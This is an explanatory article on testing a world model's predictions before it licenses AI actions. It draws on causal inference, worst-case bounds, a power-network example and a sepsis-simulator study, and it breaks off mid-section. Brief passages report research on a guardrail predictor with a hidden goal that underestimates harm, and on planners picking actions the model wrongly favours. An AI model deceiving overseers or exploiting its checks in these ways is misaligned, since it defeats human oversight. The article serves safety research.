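# Testing a world model's predictions about the effects of actions before full deployment

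## World models that decide which actions are allowed

A world model predicts how a system will evolve, including how it will respond to actions. An epidemic simulator that forecasts infections with and without school closures is a world model, and so is a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after each motor command. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes at least six kinds of object that now go by the name, some of which only generate plausible video. The sense that matters for safety is the paper's narrow one, in which the model predicts what would happen if an agent took a given sequence of actions.

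Some researchers want to use world models as gatekeepers for powerful AI systems. An AI system proposes an action, the world model predicts the consequences, and the action goes ahead only if the predicted chance of a specified harm is below a limit. This arrangement, which can be called action licensing, is attractive because nobody has to understand or trust the system that proposes the actions. But safety then depends entirely on the predictions, and a model can match every past record while being badly wrong about what happens when someone acts on its output. People therefore need a way to test the model's predictions about actions before they let it license actions across a power grid or a hospital system. The available methods differ a lot in what they can establish.

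### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of such a system, which has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that simple software can check, that the AI system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

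In the formal version, the AI system is a policy, a rule that maps everything observed and done so far to an action or to probabilities of actions. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set may contain several distributions because the modeller sometimes has no good grounds for any particular probability, which is called Knightian uncertainty. The specification assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy causes a collision within an hour. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

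Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of synthesizing DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires rejecting sequences that could help make pathogens, and the AI system has to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative bound. They also rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom, causal models that human experts have audited in full rank higher, and formally verified abstractions of physical law rank higher still. One system can combine different kinds, with rigorous models of its own sensors and much weaker models of the people around it.

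At nearly every level of that scale, the guarantee holds only relative to the model. For example, a proof that a car never hits anyone applies only to the modelled street. If the model leaves out children who run out from behind parked vans, the car could still hit one on a real street, even though the proof is valid.

One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be a sign that accurate models are possible, and that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. These are decent reasons not to dismiss the approach, but they are less help in deciding whether to use a particular model, which could still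 be inaccurate or rest on explicit assumptions that are false.

They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup controller when observations contradict the model. The backup is needed because some controllers, such as a moving car's, can't safely be turned off without a replacement. This monitoring is useful, but the observations that would reveal an error often arrive only after the action.

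### The Scientist AI guardrail

LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, is building a system called the Scientist AI, which it expects to judge whether other AI systems' actions may cause harm and to block them if so. The paper *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" as an example of a question one could ask the system. In the basic design, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and an estimate above a set threshold triggers a warning that can block the action.

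*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea. Training pushes its Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs on a fixed dataset. Under the guardrail, if acting raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α compared with abstaining, the system withholds its output and can fall back on a safe default.

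Their main theorem concerns a Predictor with a hidden goal. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce one that underestimates harm in the coordinated way such a goal would need. Their safety result is relative to Pₙ, the posterior after n observations, rather than the true distribution P*, and it does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Whether the data suffice to recognise the relevant hazards is, they write, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". A guardrail with no hidden goal can therefore still allow a disastrous action if nothing in its data indicated the danger.

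Even in a simple game, a guardrail's success depends a good deal on how it estimates harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports tests of various guardrails over 10,000 episodes of a game in which some actions kill the agent. With a guardrail that used the posterior estimate of harm, the agent never died when the rejection threshold was strict but died often when it was loose. A more cautious guardrail used the highest harm estimate from a set of candidate theories, and its performance depended strongly on the parameter that determines the set. At large values, it usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of killing the agent.

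Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme partly to build consensus that powerful AI should affect the world only through verified gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international consensus less likely than before, and the programme has shifted its focus to verification tools and societal resilience. It still aims to use AI to balance energy grids and help design clinical trials under quantitative safety guarantees. Those guarantees also depend on models of how the world responds, so the technical problem is the same with or without a treaty.

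### Setting an action and observing one

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, has exact terms for what a world model must predict if it decides which actions are allowed. An intervention, written do(a), imposes action a. P(failure | do(a)) is the failure rate that would result if someone imposed a on every case, whereas P(failure | a) is the failure rate among recorded cases in which somebody happened to choose a. The two rates can differ when something else influences both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, streets full of open umbrellas are wetter than other streets, but handing out umbrellas would not make a street wet, because rain causes both the wetness and the umbrella use.

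Potential outcomes express the same idea case by case. For each case and each available action a, let Y(a) be the outcome that would follow if the action were a, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. The failure rate under do(a) is then the average of Y(a) over all cases. Records contain only one potential outcome for each case, the one for the action taken, because the others never happen.

According to Yu and colleagues, learning the effects of actions from logged data generally requires adequate coverage and no confounding. Coverage means that the policy that produced the data had a nonzero probability of taking, in similar situations, every action the new policy may take. Confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and what happens next. Some robot laboratories come close to meeting these conditions because their logs contain all the information available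 to the controller. Models that learn from videos of people do not, because the videos do not record the actions and another error-prone model has to infer them.

Randomisation removes confounding. If a coin toss picks the action, nothing about the case can influence the choice, so before the action, the cases that receive it differ from those that don't only by chance.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) uses these ideas to define when a model is correct. A digital twin is a world model that uses simulation to predict how a real process will respond to interventions. When the real process starts in a state x₀ and the actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T are imposed on it, its outcomes follow some probability distribution. The model's simulated outcomes for the same starting state and actions also follow a distribution. The model has interventional correctness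 if the two distributions are equal for every starting state and every sequence of actions set from outside.

The definition requires a model to give correct probabilities, but not to predict the outcome of each run. A model of a fair coin, for example, is correct if it gives even odds. The probabilities must also be correct for actions that nobody has ever taken. A model that meets the definition is also right about policies that choose each action based on earlier observations, so a planner could safely use it to compare policies. However, Cornish and colleagues prove that past records alone, in any quantity, cannot show that a model meets the definition without further assumptions.

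### A model that fits the past and licenses a harmful action

Suppose that the operators of a power network have to decide again and again whether to reroute load. Rerouting saves money but puts extra stress on the lines. Over 1,000 past decisions the network was calm in 500 cases and strained in the other 500. The operators could tell the difference, and they rerouted in 90% of the calm cases but only 10% of the strained ones. Their log shows whether they acted and whether a failure followed. It does not show the condition of the network. The full facts, which only someone with the missing column could tabulate, are these:

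| Condition | Action taken? | Decisions | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Yes | 450 | 6% | 27 |
| Calm | No | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Strained | Yes | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Strained | No | 450 | 20% | 90 |

Without the condition, the log reduces to two failure rates. Of the 500 decisions to act, 42 (8.4%) ended in failure, compared with 91 (18.2%) of the 500 decisions not to act. Acting appears to cut the failure rate by more than half.

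Acting makes failure more likely in both calm conditions (6% against 2%) and strained conditions (30% against 20%). If these rates are the true effects within each condition, the failure rate would be (6% + 30%) / 2 = 18% if the operators always acted, since half of their actions would fall in calm conditions and half in strained ones. If they never acted, it would be (2% + 20%) / 2 = 11%. So P(failure | act) is 8.4%, while P(failure | do(act)) is 18%. The whole gap comes from confounding, because nine in ten of the recorded actions took place when the network was calm.

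A world model that fits this log perfectly predicts a failure rate of 8.4% after rerouting and 18.2% otherwise. Testing it on new records does not expose the problem as long as the same operators keep deciding in the same way, because the failure rate after rerouting is still 8.4% in those records. If the model then decides which actions are allowed, with a limit of 10% on predicted failures, it approves rerouting every time. If the network now reroutes at every opportunity, the failure rate settles at 18%, or 180 failures per 1,000 decisions, compared with 133 under the old operators and 110 if nobody had ever rerouted.

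A model that treats the association in the log as the effect of acting can still approve a harmful action when harm is measured relative to inaction, as Bengio and colleagues do. In the log, acting is associated with log-odds of failure that are lower by about 0.89, so the action would pass any threshold of zero or more. Acting actually raises the log-odds by about 0.57. A good Bayesian predictor would give some weight to the possibility of an unrecorded cause, and might therefore reject the action. The log isn't enough to determine the right weight, so the decision would depend on the prior and any other evidence the predictor had.

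Comparing predictions with the log also makes the better model look worse. A model that correctly predicted 18% after acting would seem far off because the log records 8.4%. Cornish and colleagues describe the same problem with cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes a car with old ones skid. Drivers know roughly how old their pads are, so they brake hard almost only when it works, but the dataset does not record pad age. A simulator that covers only cars with new pads therefore matches the data well, while one that covers the full range of cars appears less accurate.

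If the log had included the condition of the network, the estimate could be corrected simply by weighting the failure rate for each condition by how common that condition is, which gives 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 30% = 18%. This works only if no other unrecorded factor matters and the operators sometimes acted under each condition. They acted under strain 50 times. If they had never done so, the log could not have supplied the 30% figure, and the model's estimate would have been a guess. If a coin toss had decided whether to act, there would have been no need to record the condition. Both groups would have had roughly the same mix of calm and strained cases, and their failure rates would have come out near 18% and 11% even if nobody suspected that the condition mattered.

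A correct model still needs a sensible specification. Even when the data include the network's condition, a flat 10% limit on the failure rate would allow rerouting on a calm network, where it triples the rate from 2% to 6%. A limit on how much an action raises the failure rate compared with doing nothing could be set low enough to rule this out. This is a good argument for the relative measure, provided that the model predicts both failure rates correctly.

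### How model error enters the guarantee

Suppose a verifier has shown that, in the world model, a policy causes harm with probability at most p. The bound this gives for the real world depends on how much the real and modelled distributions of whole trajectories, from the first action to the last, differ under that policy. A suitable measure is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most e, the real probability of harm is at most p + e, because harm is one such event.

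In the power network, the trajectory is a single decision with two possible outcomes, and e is 18% − 8.4%, or 9.6 percentage points. The bound is therefore 8.4% + 9.6% = 18%, which is the real failure rate. The same model has zero error when measured against the log. The guarantee must use the error under the policy that the model will be used to approve, and a good fit to data from a different policy does not show how large that error is.

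For longer plans, it is often easier to consider the error of a single step. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution for the next step is within e of the real one. The model and the world can then be paired so that, if they have matched so far, they produce the same next step with probability at least 1 − e. They match for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H, so the probability that they differ at some step is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H, which is never more than H × e. The real probability of harm is therefore at most the modelled probability plus H × e. Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this for a policy proved safe in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most e per step, the policy should be safe over H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H.

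The guarantee can fall far short of what is needed when harm must be very rare. Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is one in a million, the plan has 100 steps, and the model's error is one in a thousand at each step, which would be excellent for most purposes. Even if the verifier proves that harm is impossible in the model, the guarantee for the real world is only that the probability of harm is at most 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, which is some 95,000 times the limit. Meeting the limit would require an error of no more than one in a hundred million per step.

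The bound is a worst case because it assumes that all of the error falls on harmful outcomes. Much of the error might concern trivial details, such as the exact minute a parcel arrives, so real harm could be far below 9.5%. But there is reason to expect the errors that matter to understate harm. Yu and colleagues point to an established finding in reinforcement learning that planners choose actions for which the model is too optimistic, so better average accuracy does not prevent catastrophic failures on the chosen actions.

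*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has hardly any data from there, and forklifts use the route. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until better evidence comes in.

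A model can avoid the error term by returning a set of distributions. If the real distribution is in the set and the verifier checks every member, the guarantee applies in full to the real system. However, the verifier will refuse more actions. For the power network, a set wide enough to include 18% would correctly fail the 10% limit, but equally wide sets would also block many harmless actions. This approach still requires evidence that the set is wide enough.

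### Four questions for each kind of evidence

That evidence can come from past records, reweighted logs of decisions, environments that testers can reset, simulated runs, randomised trials or staged releases. Each provides some information about the model's error under some set of actions and circumstances. The same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Which actions does it cover? The operators' log contains 50 cases of rerouting under strain and could easily have contained none. Evidence about the main corridor leaves the error on the shortcut unknown, and the shortcut is where the planner wants to go.

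2. What does it assume? To read an effect straight off the operators' log, one has to assume that no unrecorded factor drove both their choices and the failures. That assumption is false, and nothing in the log gives it away. A coin toss replaces it with a fact about how the trial worked.

3. How rare a harm can it detect? Fifty cases are enough to notice a failure rate of 30%. They are useless for telling a harm that strikes once in a million decisions from one that strikes once in ten thousand, because both would most likely leave all fifty cases clean.

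4. Does it survive a change of scale? Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without needing its test driver. The record supports a low failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Wide use of a model can in this way change the very outcomes it predicts, an effect known as performativity, and a test on a handful of cars would give no sign of it.

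## What records of past actions can prove or disprove

The easiest evidence to get about a world model's predictions is usually a log that somebody already keeps. Hospitals record treatments and patients' outcomes, and grid operators record switching decisions and failures. The power network's log was misleading because it lacked one column, and with that column simple weighting gave the right answer. Statisticians have worked out when such a correction is possible. When it isn't, records can still prove a model wrong, but proving it right requires assumptions from outside the data.

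### Adjusting for what the log contains

The weighting is a case of the back-door adjustment formula. Let a be the action, y the outcome and z the recorded circumstances of the decision. Then

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) × P(z)

This calculation gave 18% for rerouting. The raw rate of 8.4% averages the same two failure rates but weights them by P(z | a) instead of P(z), so calm conditions count too much.

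The formula is valid only for some choices of z. The back-door criterion identifies such choices using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The variables in z must block every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. The network's condition lies on such a path, since it influences both the operators' choice and the failures. z must also exclude anything that the action affects. If rerouting causes failures by heating the lines, comparing only cases with equally hot lines would hide the harm. The formula also requires coverage, which means that the records include cases of the action at every value of z that occurs.

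If the log omits the condition, nobody can compute the right-hand side of the formula. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, distinguishes this problem from ordinary statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. A hidden confounder can leave an effect unknown even with infinite data.

Anyone who applies the formula assumes that no such confounder exists. In medicine, as Taufiq explains, this means that the dataset captures all the information clinicians use to choose treatments. This is implausible for most hospital records, which rarely mention that a patient looked frail. Cornish and colleagues describe two situations in which the assumption is reasonable. The first is a randomised trial, and the second is a process in which the recorded history and the action completely determine what happens next, so unrecorded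 factors have no further effect. Unlike hospital care, some low-level physics and engineering problems come close to the second situation.

### What a causal graph adds

With a graph, an analyst can sometimes compute an effect despite a hidden confounder. Suppose that rerouting causes failures only by heating the lines, and that the log includes line temperature. The analyst could estimate how rerouting changes the temperature and how the temperature changes the failure rate, then combine the two estimates. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the conditions under which this is valid, one of which is that nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the intermediate variable. The power network does not meet this condition, because strain heats the lines and also discourages the operators from rerouting.

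Judea Pearl's do-calculus covers such cases in general. Its three rules rewrite a probability that contains do(a). They let an analyst add or drop an observation, exchange an imposed action for an observed one, and add or drop an imposed action, provided that the graph shows certain variables to be independent. If repeated use of the rules removes every do(), the analyst can compute the resulting formula from the log. Huang and Valtorta (2012) proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that the rules can always produce such a formula if the graph and non-experimental data determine the effect.

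*On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that this doesn't hold for arbitrary collections of datasets. In its counterexample, three datasets each cover two of four variables. Together with the graph, they determine the joint distribution of another pair of the variables, but no sequence of the rules derives it. An analyst who has only partial logs therefore can't conclude from a failed search for a derivation that the logs can't determine the effect.

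These results assume that the graph is correct and that every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring. Do-calculus shows what follows from a graph, but not whether the graph is correct. If an engineer draws a single arrow from rerouting to failure and leaves out strain, do-calculus will return 8.4%.

An effect measured in one setting may not hold in another. If a second power network is strained 80% of the time, and rerouting causes the same failure rates there within each condition, always rerouting would lead to failures in 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 30% = 25.2% of cases. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* describes how to check whether an effect carries over. The analyst marks on the graph every variable that differs between the two settings, removes the arrows into the action, and looks for open paths from the marks to the outcome. If there are none,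 the effect carries over unchanged. If measured variables block all the paths, it carries over after reweighting by those variables. Reweighting by condition would not be enough if the second network also had older lines, which fail more often in both conditions, and nobody had recorded their age.

World models nearly always need this step because they are trained on data from one place and period and used in another. Most of the methods assume that the settings are alike in some specified respect, so *Data integration in causal inference* recommends routinely checking how much the results would change if that assumption is wrong.

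### Two networks with the same log

In a hypothetical second network, the operators toss a coin to decide whether to reroute, and rerouting actually cuts the failure rate from 18.2% to 8.4%. Over 1,000 decisions, its log would typically show about 500 reroutes with 42 failures and 500 decisions not to reroute with 91 failures. The original network's log looks the same, so no analysis of the two logs can tell the networks apart. Yet a model that predicts an 8.4% failure rate after rerouting is correct only for the hypothetical network.

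Cornish and colleagues prove that the problem arises for any sequence of actions that the people in the records did not always follow. Even an infinitely large dataset would give only the probability distribution of the records, which does not determine what would happen if someone imposed that sequence.

The proof constructs a second world that matches the first in every case where people followed the sequence. In the other cases, the proof changes the outcome that the sequence would have produced to an arbitrary value. Nobody observed those outcomes, so the records are the same in both worlds, but the effect of imposing the sequence is different. A test that certified a model as interventionally correct from records alone would therefore certify it in both worlds, and would be wrong in at least one.

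Causal inference researchers have known this for decades, though Cornish and colleagues suspect that people who build digital twins are less familiar with it. For robots, Yu and colleagues conclude that when hidden factors may be present, testers have to carry out the actions to measure a model's error.

The theorem does not rule out using records to disprove a model. If a correct model must satisfy some condition, and the records show that the model violates it, then the model is wrong no matter how confounded the records are. Finding conditions that records can contradict is difficult.

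### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski supplied one in 1990. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives it for outcomes that either happen or don't. The failure rate under a policy of always acting has two parts:

P(failure | do(act)) = P(failure | acted) × P(acted) + r × P(did not act)

Here r is the failure rate there would have been if people had acted in the cases where they didn't. The log supplies everything except r, which must lie between 0 and 1. In the power network, operators acted in 500 of 1,000 cases, and 42 of those (8.4%) ended in failure. If acting would have caused no failures in the other 500 cases, the overall rate is 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%. If it would have caused a failure in every one, the rate is 542 in 1,000, or 54.2%. The true figure of 18% must lie between these bounds because they hold however the operators chose when to act.

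A model that predicts a 3% failure rate is therefore wrong, whatever the hidden factors are. With a real log, the margin of error matters too. But the harmful model from the earlier example predicts 8.4%, which is within the bounds.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of cases in which people did not take the action. Proving that an action's failure rate is below 10%, without further assumptions, therefore requires that people took it in more than 90% of logged cases. For a limit of one in a million, they must have done otherwise less than once in a million cases. Worst-case bounds are nearly useless for approving new actions, because they can prove a low failure rate only for actions people already take almost every time.

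Records are even less useful for a guardrail that compares acting with not acting. By the same reasoning, the failure rate if nobody ever rerouted lies between 9.1% and 59.1%. Rerouting could therefore lower the failure rate by as much as 54.9 percentage points or raise it by as much as 45.1. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so without assumptions, records can never establish whether an action raises or lowers the risk.

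If the log includes the condition, the same method gives bounds of 5.4% to 15.4% for rerouting a calm network and 3% to 93% for rerouting a strained one. The calm range is much narrower because operators usually rerouted in calm conditions. Averaging the two ranges gives 4.2% to 54.2% again, so recording the condition doesn't narrow the overall bounds, but it allows sharper tests of the model in conditions where operators usually rerouted.

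### Bounds for sequences of actions

Worst-case bounds become very wide when a plan has several steps, because few records match the whole plan. Cornish and colleagues therefore developed subgroup bounds that take into account what happened during the plan.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the plan is to give fluids in each of two hours. In the first hour, 900 patients receive fluids. Of those, 300 then have low blood pressure, and doctors give 270 of them fluids again. The other 600 have normal blood pressure, and only 60 of them get a second dose. In total, 330 patients followed the plan, so Manski's bounds for all 1,000 span 67% of the possible range of outcomes.

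Now suppose the question concerns patients who would have low pressure after a first dose. Nobody knows whether the 100 patients who received no fluids in the first hour would belong to this subgroup, so the method keeps them all and makes worst-case assumptions about them. It also keeps the 300 who received fluids and had low pressure, and drops the 600 who are known not to belong. Of the 400 patients left, 270 followed the plan, so the bounds now span only 32.5% of the range.

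In general, the method compares each record with the plan until the two diverge, and keeps the record if the observations up to that point fit the subgroup. Some of the patients it keeps may not belong to the subgroup, but including them can only widen the bounds, so the bounds remain valid. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without adding assumptions.

Their test of a model works as follows:

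1. Testers set aside a small part of the records and use it only to decide what to test. This prevents them from choosing comparisons that look bad by chance in the data they will test on.

2. They choose an outcome, a time, a sequence of actions and a subgroup. They also choose a lowest and a highest value for the outcome, and count anything beyond those limits as equal to the limit.

3. They calculate the bounds from the remaining records. A record that follows the whole sequence contributes its real outcome. One that departs from it contributes the lowest value to the lower bound and the highest value to the upper bound.

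4. They run the model from starting states found in the records, impose the same actions, and average the outcomes of the simulated runs that fall in the subgroup.

5. They add margins of error to the bounds and to the model's average. If the average still lies outside the bounds, they reject the model's prediction.

6. They make the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni method keeps the probability of even one false rejection, across all the tests, at or below 5%.

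### A test of a physiology simulator

Cornish and colleagues tried this on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body for medical training and research. They compared it with 11,677 trajectories of adult sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care records. Each trajectory covered four hours, with hourly measurements and doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They sorted each kind of dose into five bands, which gave 25 possible actions per hour, or 390,625 possible sequences over four hours.

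The study used 583 of the trajectories to choose the tests and 11,094 to carry them out. The tests covered 721 combinations of outcome, time, treatment and subgroup. Each combination had two hypotheses, that the simulator's average is not too low and that it is not too high, making 1,442 in all. The tests used 26,115 simulated runs.

After correcting for multiple tests, they rejected 85 hypotheses. Their text reports rejections for ten physiological quantities, but their full results list nine under the new bounds, plus arterial oxygen pressure, for which only Manski's original bounds gave a rejection. Chloride had the most rejections (24), followed by sodium (21) and potassium (13). Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. Manski's original bounds led to only 22 rejections on a smaller set of hypotheses, so conditioning on intermediate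 observations was worthwhile.

These findings are useful to a developer, but they don't identify the cause. Pulse accepts only seven of the patient's characteristics as starting values and sets the others, including sodium and chloride, to defaults. The problem could therefore be in the starting values, the equations for physiology or both.

The study also shows that comparing a simulator's output directly with records can mislead. Cornish and colleagues plotted the simulated and recorded averages of bicarbonate in the blood for two combinations of treatment and subgroup. The test rejected the simulator's prediction in the first hour for the combination whose averages were close together, but did not reject it at any hour for the one whose averages were further apart. For glucose, two pairs of histograms looked alike, but only one led to a rejection.

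Confounding can explain a larger gap between a prediction and the logged rate when fewer people followed the treatment. In the power network, the log shows a 6% failure rate for rerouting in calm conditions. A prediction of 17% is 11 points above the logged rate and falls outside the bounds of 5.4% to 15.4%, so it is wrong. In strained conditions, the log shows a 30% failure rate. A prediction of 60% is 30 points above that but falls within the bounds of 3% to 93%. This prediction is also wrong, but the log can't prove it.

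### What a model that passes has shown

The tests rejected none of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate. Pulse may simulate heart rate well, or the bounds may have been too wide to expose its errors. The statistical method is also conservative. With 200 records, its margin of error for a single test is about 10% of the outcome's range, and about 17% at the strictest threshold that 1,442 tests require. The model's average has a separate margin of error. When Cornish and colleagues used a less conservative method based on resampling the data, the number of rejections rose from 85 to 281. The absence of rejections is therefore some evidence in a model's favor, but its strength depends on how well the tests could detect errors.

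Records of past actions are of little use for testing predictions about rare harms. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the same method with a million records has a margin of about 0.14 percentage points, more than a thousand times a limit of one in a million. Other statistical methods do better with rare events, but they can't remove the uncertainty about cases in which people never took the action. The Pulse study also limited each outcome to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles, so its tests don't measure how far beyond that range a patient's sodium goes, which is often what a doctor most needs to know.

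The test relies on the process staying the same after deployment as it was in the records. If a new drug or a new kind of patient changes how people respond to treatment, a prediction that passed may become wrong, and a rejected one may become right.

Problems can also arise when a model takes over from people partway through. If operators have rerouted three times in the past hour, their choices suggest that the network is calm. A model that correctly predicts the effects of imposed actions can still fail to account for this evidence, so its next forecast may be wrong. Cornish and colleagues suggest treating everything before the handover as part of the starting state and testing the model from there.

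### Between no confounding and the worst case

If we assume no confounding, the estimated failure rate for always rerouting is 8.4%, which is too low. Without any assumptions, we can only place the rate between 4.2% and 54.2%, which is too wide to be of much use. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) recommends adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

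Suppose engineers know that rerouting, which puts extra stress on the lines, never prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls this kind of assumption monotone treatment response. The 91 cases that failed without rerouting would then also have failed with it. Adding them to the 42 observed failures raises the lower bound to 133 in 1,000, or 13.3%. This rules out the harmful model's 8.4% and any other rate that meets the 10% limit, so the operators could have rejected the model without recording the network's condition. If rerouting sometimes relieves an overloaded line, however, the assumption fails and the lower bound drops again.

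Sensitivity analysis instead sets a numerical limit on how strong the confounding could be. In a simple version, the odds for the unknown rate r may differ from the odds for the observed 8.4% by at most a factor of k. Setting k to 1 means assuming no confounding, and letting k grow without limit gives the worst-case bounds again.

| Largest allowed factor k | Failure rate if operators always reroute |
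|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% |
| 1.4 | 7.3% to 9.9% |
| 2 | 6.4% to 11.9% |
| 4.2 | 5.3% to 18.1% |
| 10 | 4.7% to 28.1% |
| No limit | 4.2% to 54.2% |

With a 10% limit on failures, approval is justified only if k is no more than about 1.4. The true value in the example is about 4.2. Nobody could learn that from the log, but an engineer who knows that operators avoid rerouting a strained network would be unlikely to believe that k is as low as 1.4. The analysis turns a vague worry about hidden factors into a specific claim that people who know the system can dispute. However, choosing k is still a matter of judgement, and someone who wants the action approved will be tempted to choose a low value.

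*Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) applies the same idea to gaps in coverage. Its example is a digital twin that predicts what happens when patients stop taking weight-loss drugs. Patients who are doing well after six months and have no side effects may almost never stop, so the records contain no comparable cases. The twin's predictions for these patients have to rely on equations for how the body gains and loses weight. Cao introduces a number, ε, for how far reality may depart from those equations. When ε is zero, the equations can give a single answer, and as ε grows, the range of possible answers widens towards the worst-case bounds.

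Cao tested the method on simulated patients, for whom the right answer was known. For patients with comparable cases in the records, four twins fitted to the same data had average errors ranging from 0.06 to 1.37 percentage points of body weight. A correction that also used the estimated probabilities of each treatment decision reduced every error to 0.04 points or less. For the 10.6% without comparable cases, an extrapolation that ignored the equations was off by about half a point, with no sign that it was wrong. The data ruled out the smallest values of ε that Cao tried, including zero. For every remaining value, the bounds contained the truth in at least 99.5% of the simulations, but with the less restrictive version of the twin they were 2.2 to 3.0 points wide.

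These results assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to stop and the patient's later weight. Cao's ε accounts for missing cases but not for hidden confounders, and a real hospital dataset may well have both. Later records can help with the missing cases. If a drug shortage forces some successful patients to stop, their outcomes may show that a chosen ε was too small, but they cannot show that it is large enough for the patients who still never stop.

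## Estimating a new policy from logged decisions

Some logs record everything that influenced the choice of action, and the people in them did not always choose the same way in the same situation. Such a log can be used to estimate how a new policy would perform, whereas worst-case bounds give only a range. Estimating a policy's performance from data collected under a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. It is useful for testing a world model mainly because it can work directly from recorded outcomes, which provides a check that does not depend on the model.

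### Reweighting the operators' log

Suppose the power network's log records whether the network was calm or strained. The operators rerouted in 90% of calm cases and 10% of strained ones, and the new policy would always reroute. Each logged case gets an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action in those circumstances divided by the operators' probability of taking it. Cases in which the operators rerouted a calm network get a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and cases in which they rerouted a strained one get a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. Cases in which they did not reroute get a weight of zero, because the new policy would never make that choice.

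The 27 failures after rerouting in calm conditions now count as 30, and the 15 under strain count as 150. The total is 180 failures per 1,000 decisions, or 18%, which is the true rate. The back-door formula gave the same answer by averaging failure rates. The weights correct for the operators' preference for rerouting when the network was calm.

Like the back-door formula, the method needs coverage and no confounding. It also needs the probability that the old policy gave each action it took. An automated system can log these probabilities, but for human operators an analyst has to estimate them, and mistakes can lead to large errors in the result. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports a simulation in which no sequence of decisions could earn a total reward above 16. With the wrong probabilities, one common weighted estimate was too high by 79 on average.

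### How many trials a reweighted log is worth

Half of the total weight in the operators' log falls on just 50 cases, so the estimate is much less precise than 1,000 trials of the new policy would be. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of direct trials:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,556, so the log's effective sample size is 1,000² / 5,556, or about 180 trials.

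This rule of thumb assumes that outcomes vary about as much in the heavily weighted cases as in the others. Here they vary more, because failures are more common under strain. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 3.9 percentage points, about the same as 98 direct trials would give. The estimate is still precise enough to cast serious doubt on the harmful model from the first example, since that model's prediction of 8.4% is about 2.5 standard errors below 18%.

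The weight for a plan with several decisions is the product of the weights for each decision. Suppose the operators make five decisions in a row, and the network's condition each time is independent of what happened before. The mean squared weight is then 5.56 to the fifth power, or about 5,290, so 10,000 logged sequences provide about as much information as two trials of always rerouting.

The log lacks the evidence that matters most. A policy of always rerouting would reroute under strain five times in a row in one sequence out of 32. The old operators did this in about three sequences out of ten million, so a log of 10,000 sequences has a 0.3% chance of containing an example. If rerouting five times in a row under strain brought down the whole network, the log would almost certainly contain no evidence of it.

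### Estimators for sequences of decisions

Several formulas are designed to get more out of the same data. Suppose the log contains n sequences of H decisions each. Let w_t be the importance weight of the decision at step t, given everything observed up to then, and let W_t = w_1 × w_2 × … × w_t. Let r_t be the reward at step t, which can also be a count of failures, and let R be the total reward for the sequence. The outer sums below run over the logged sequences.

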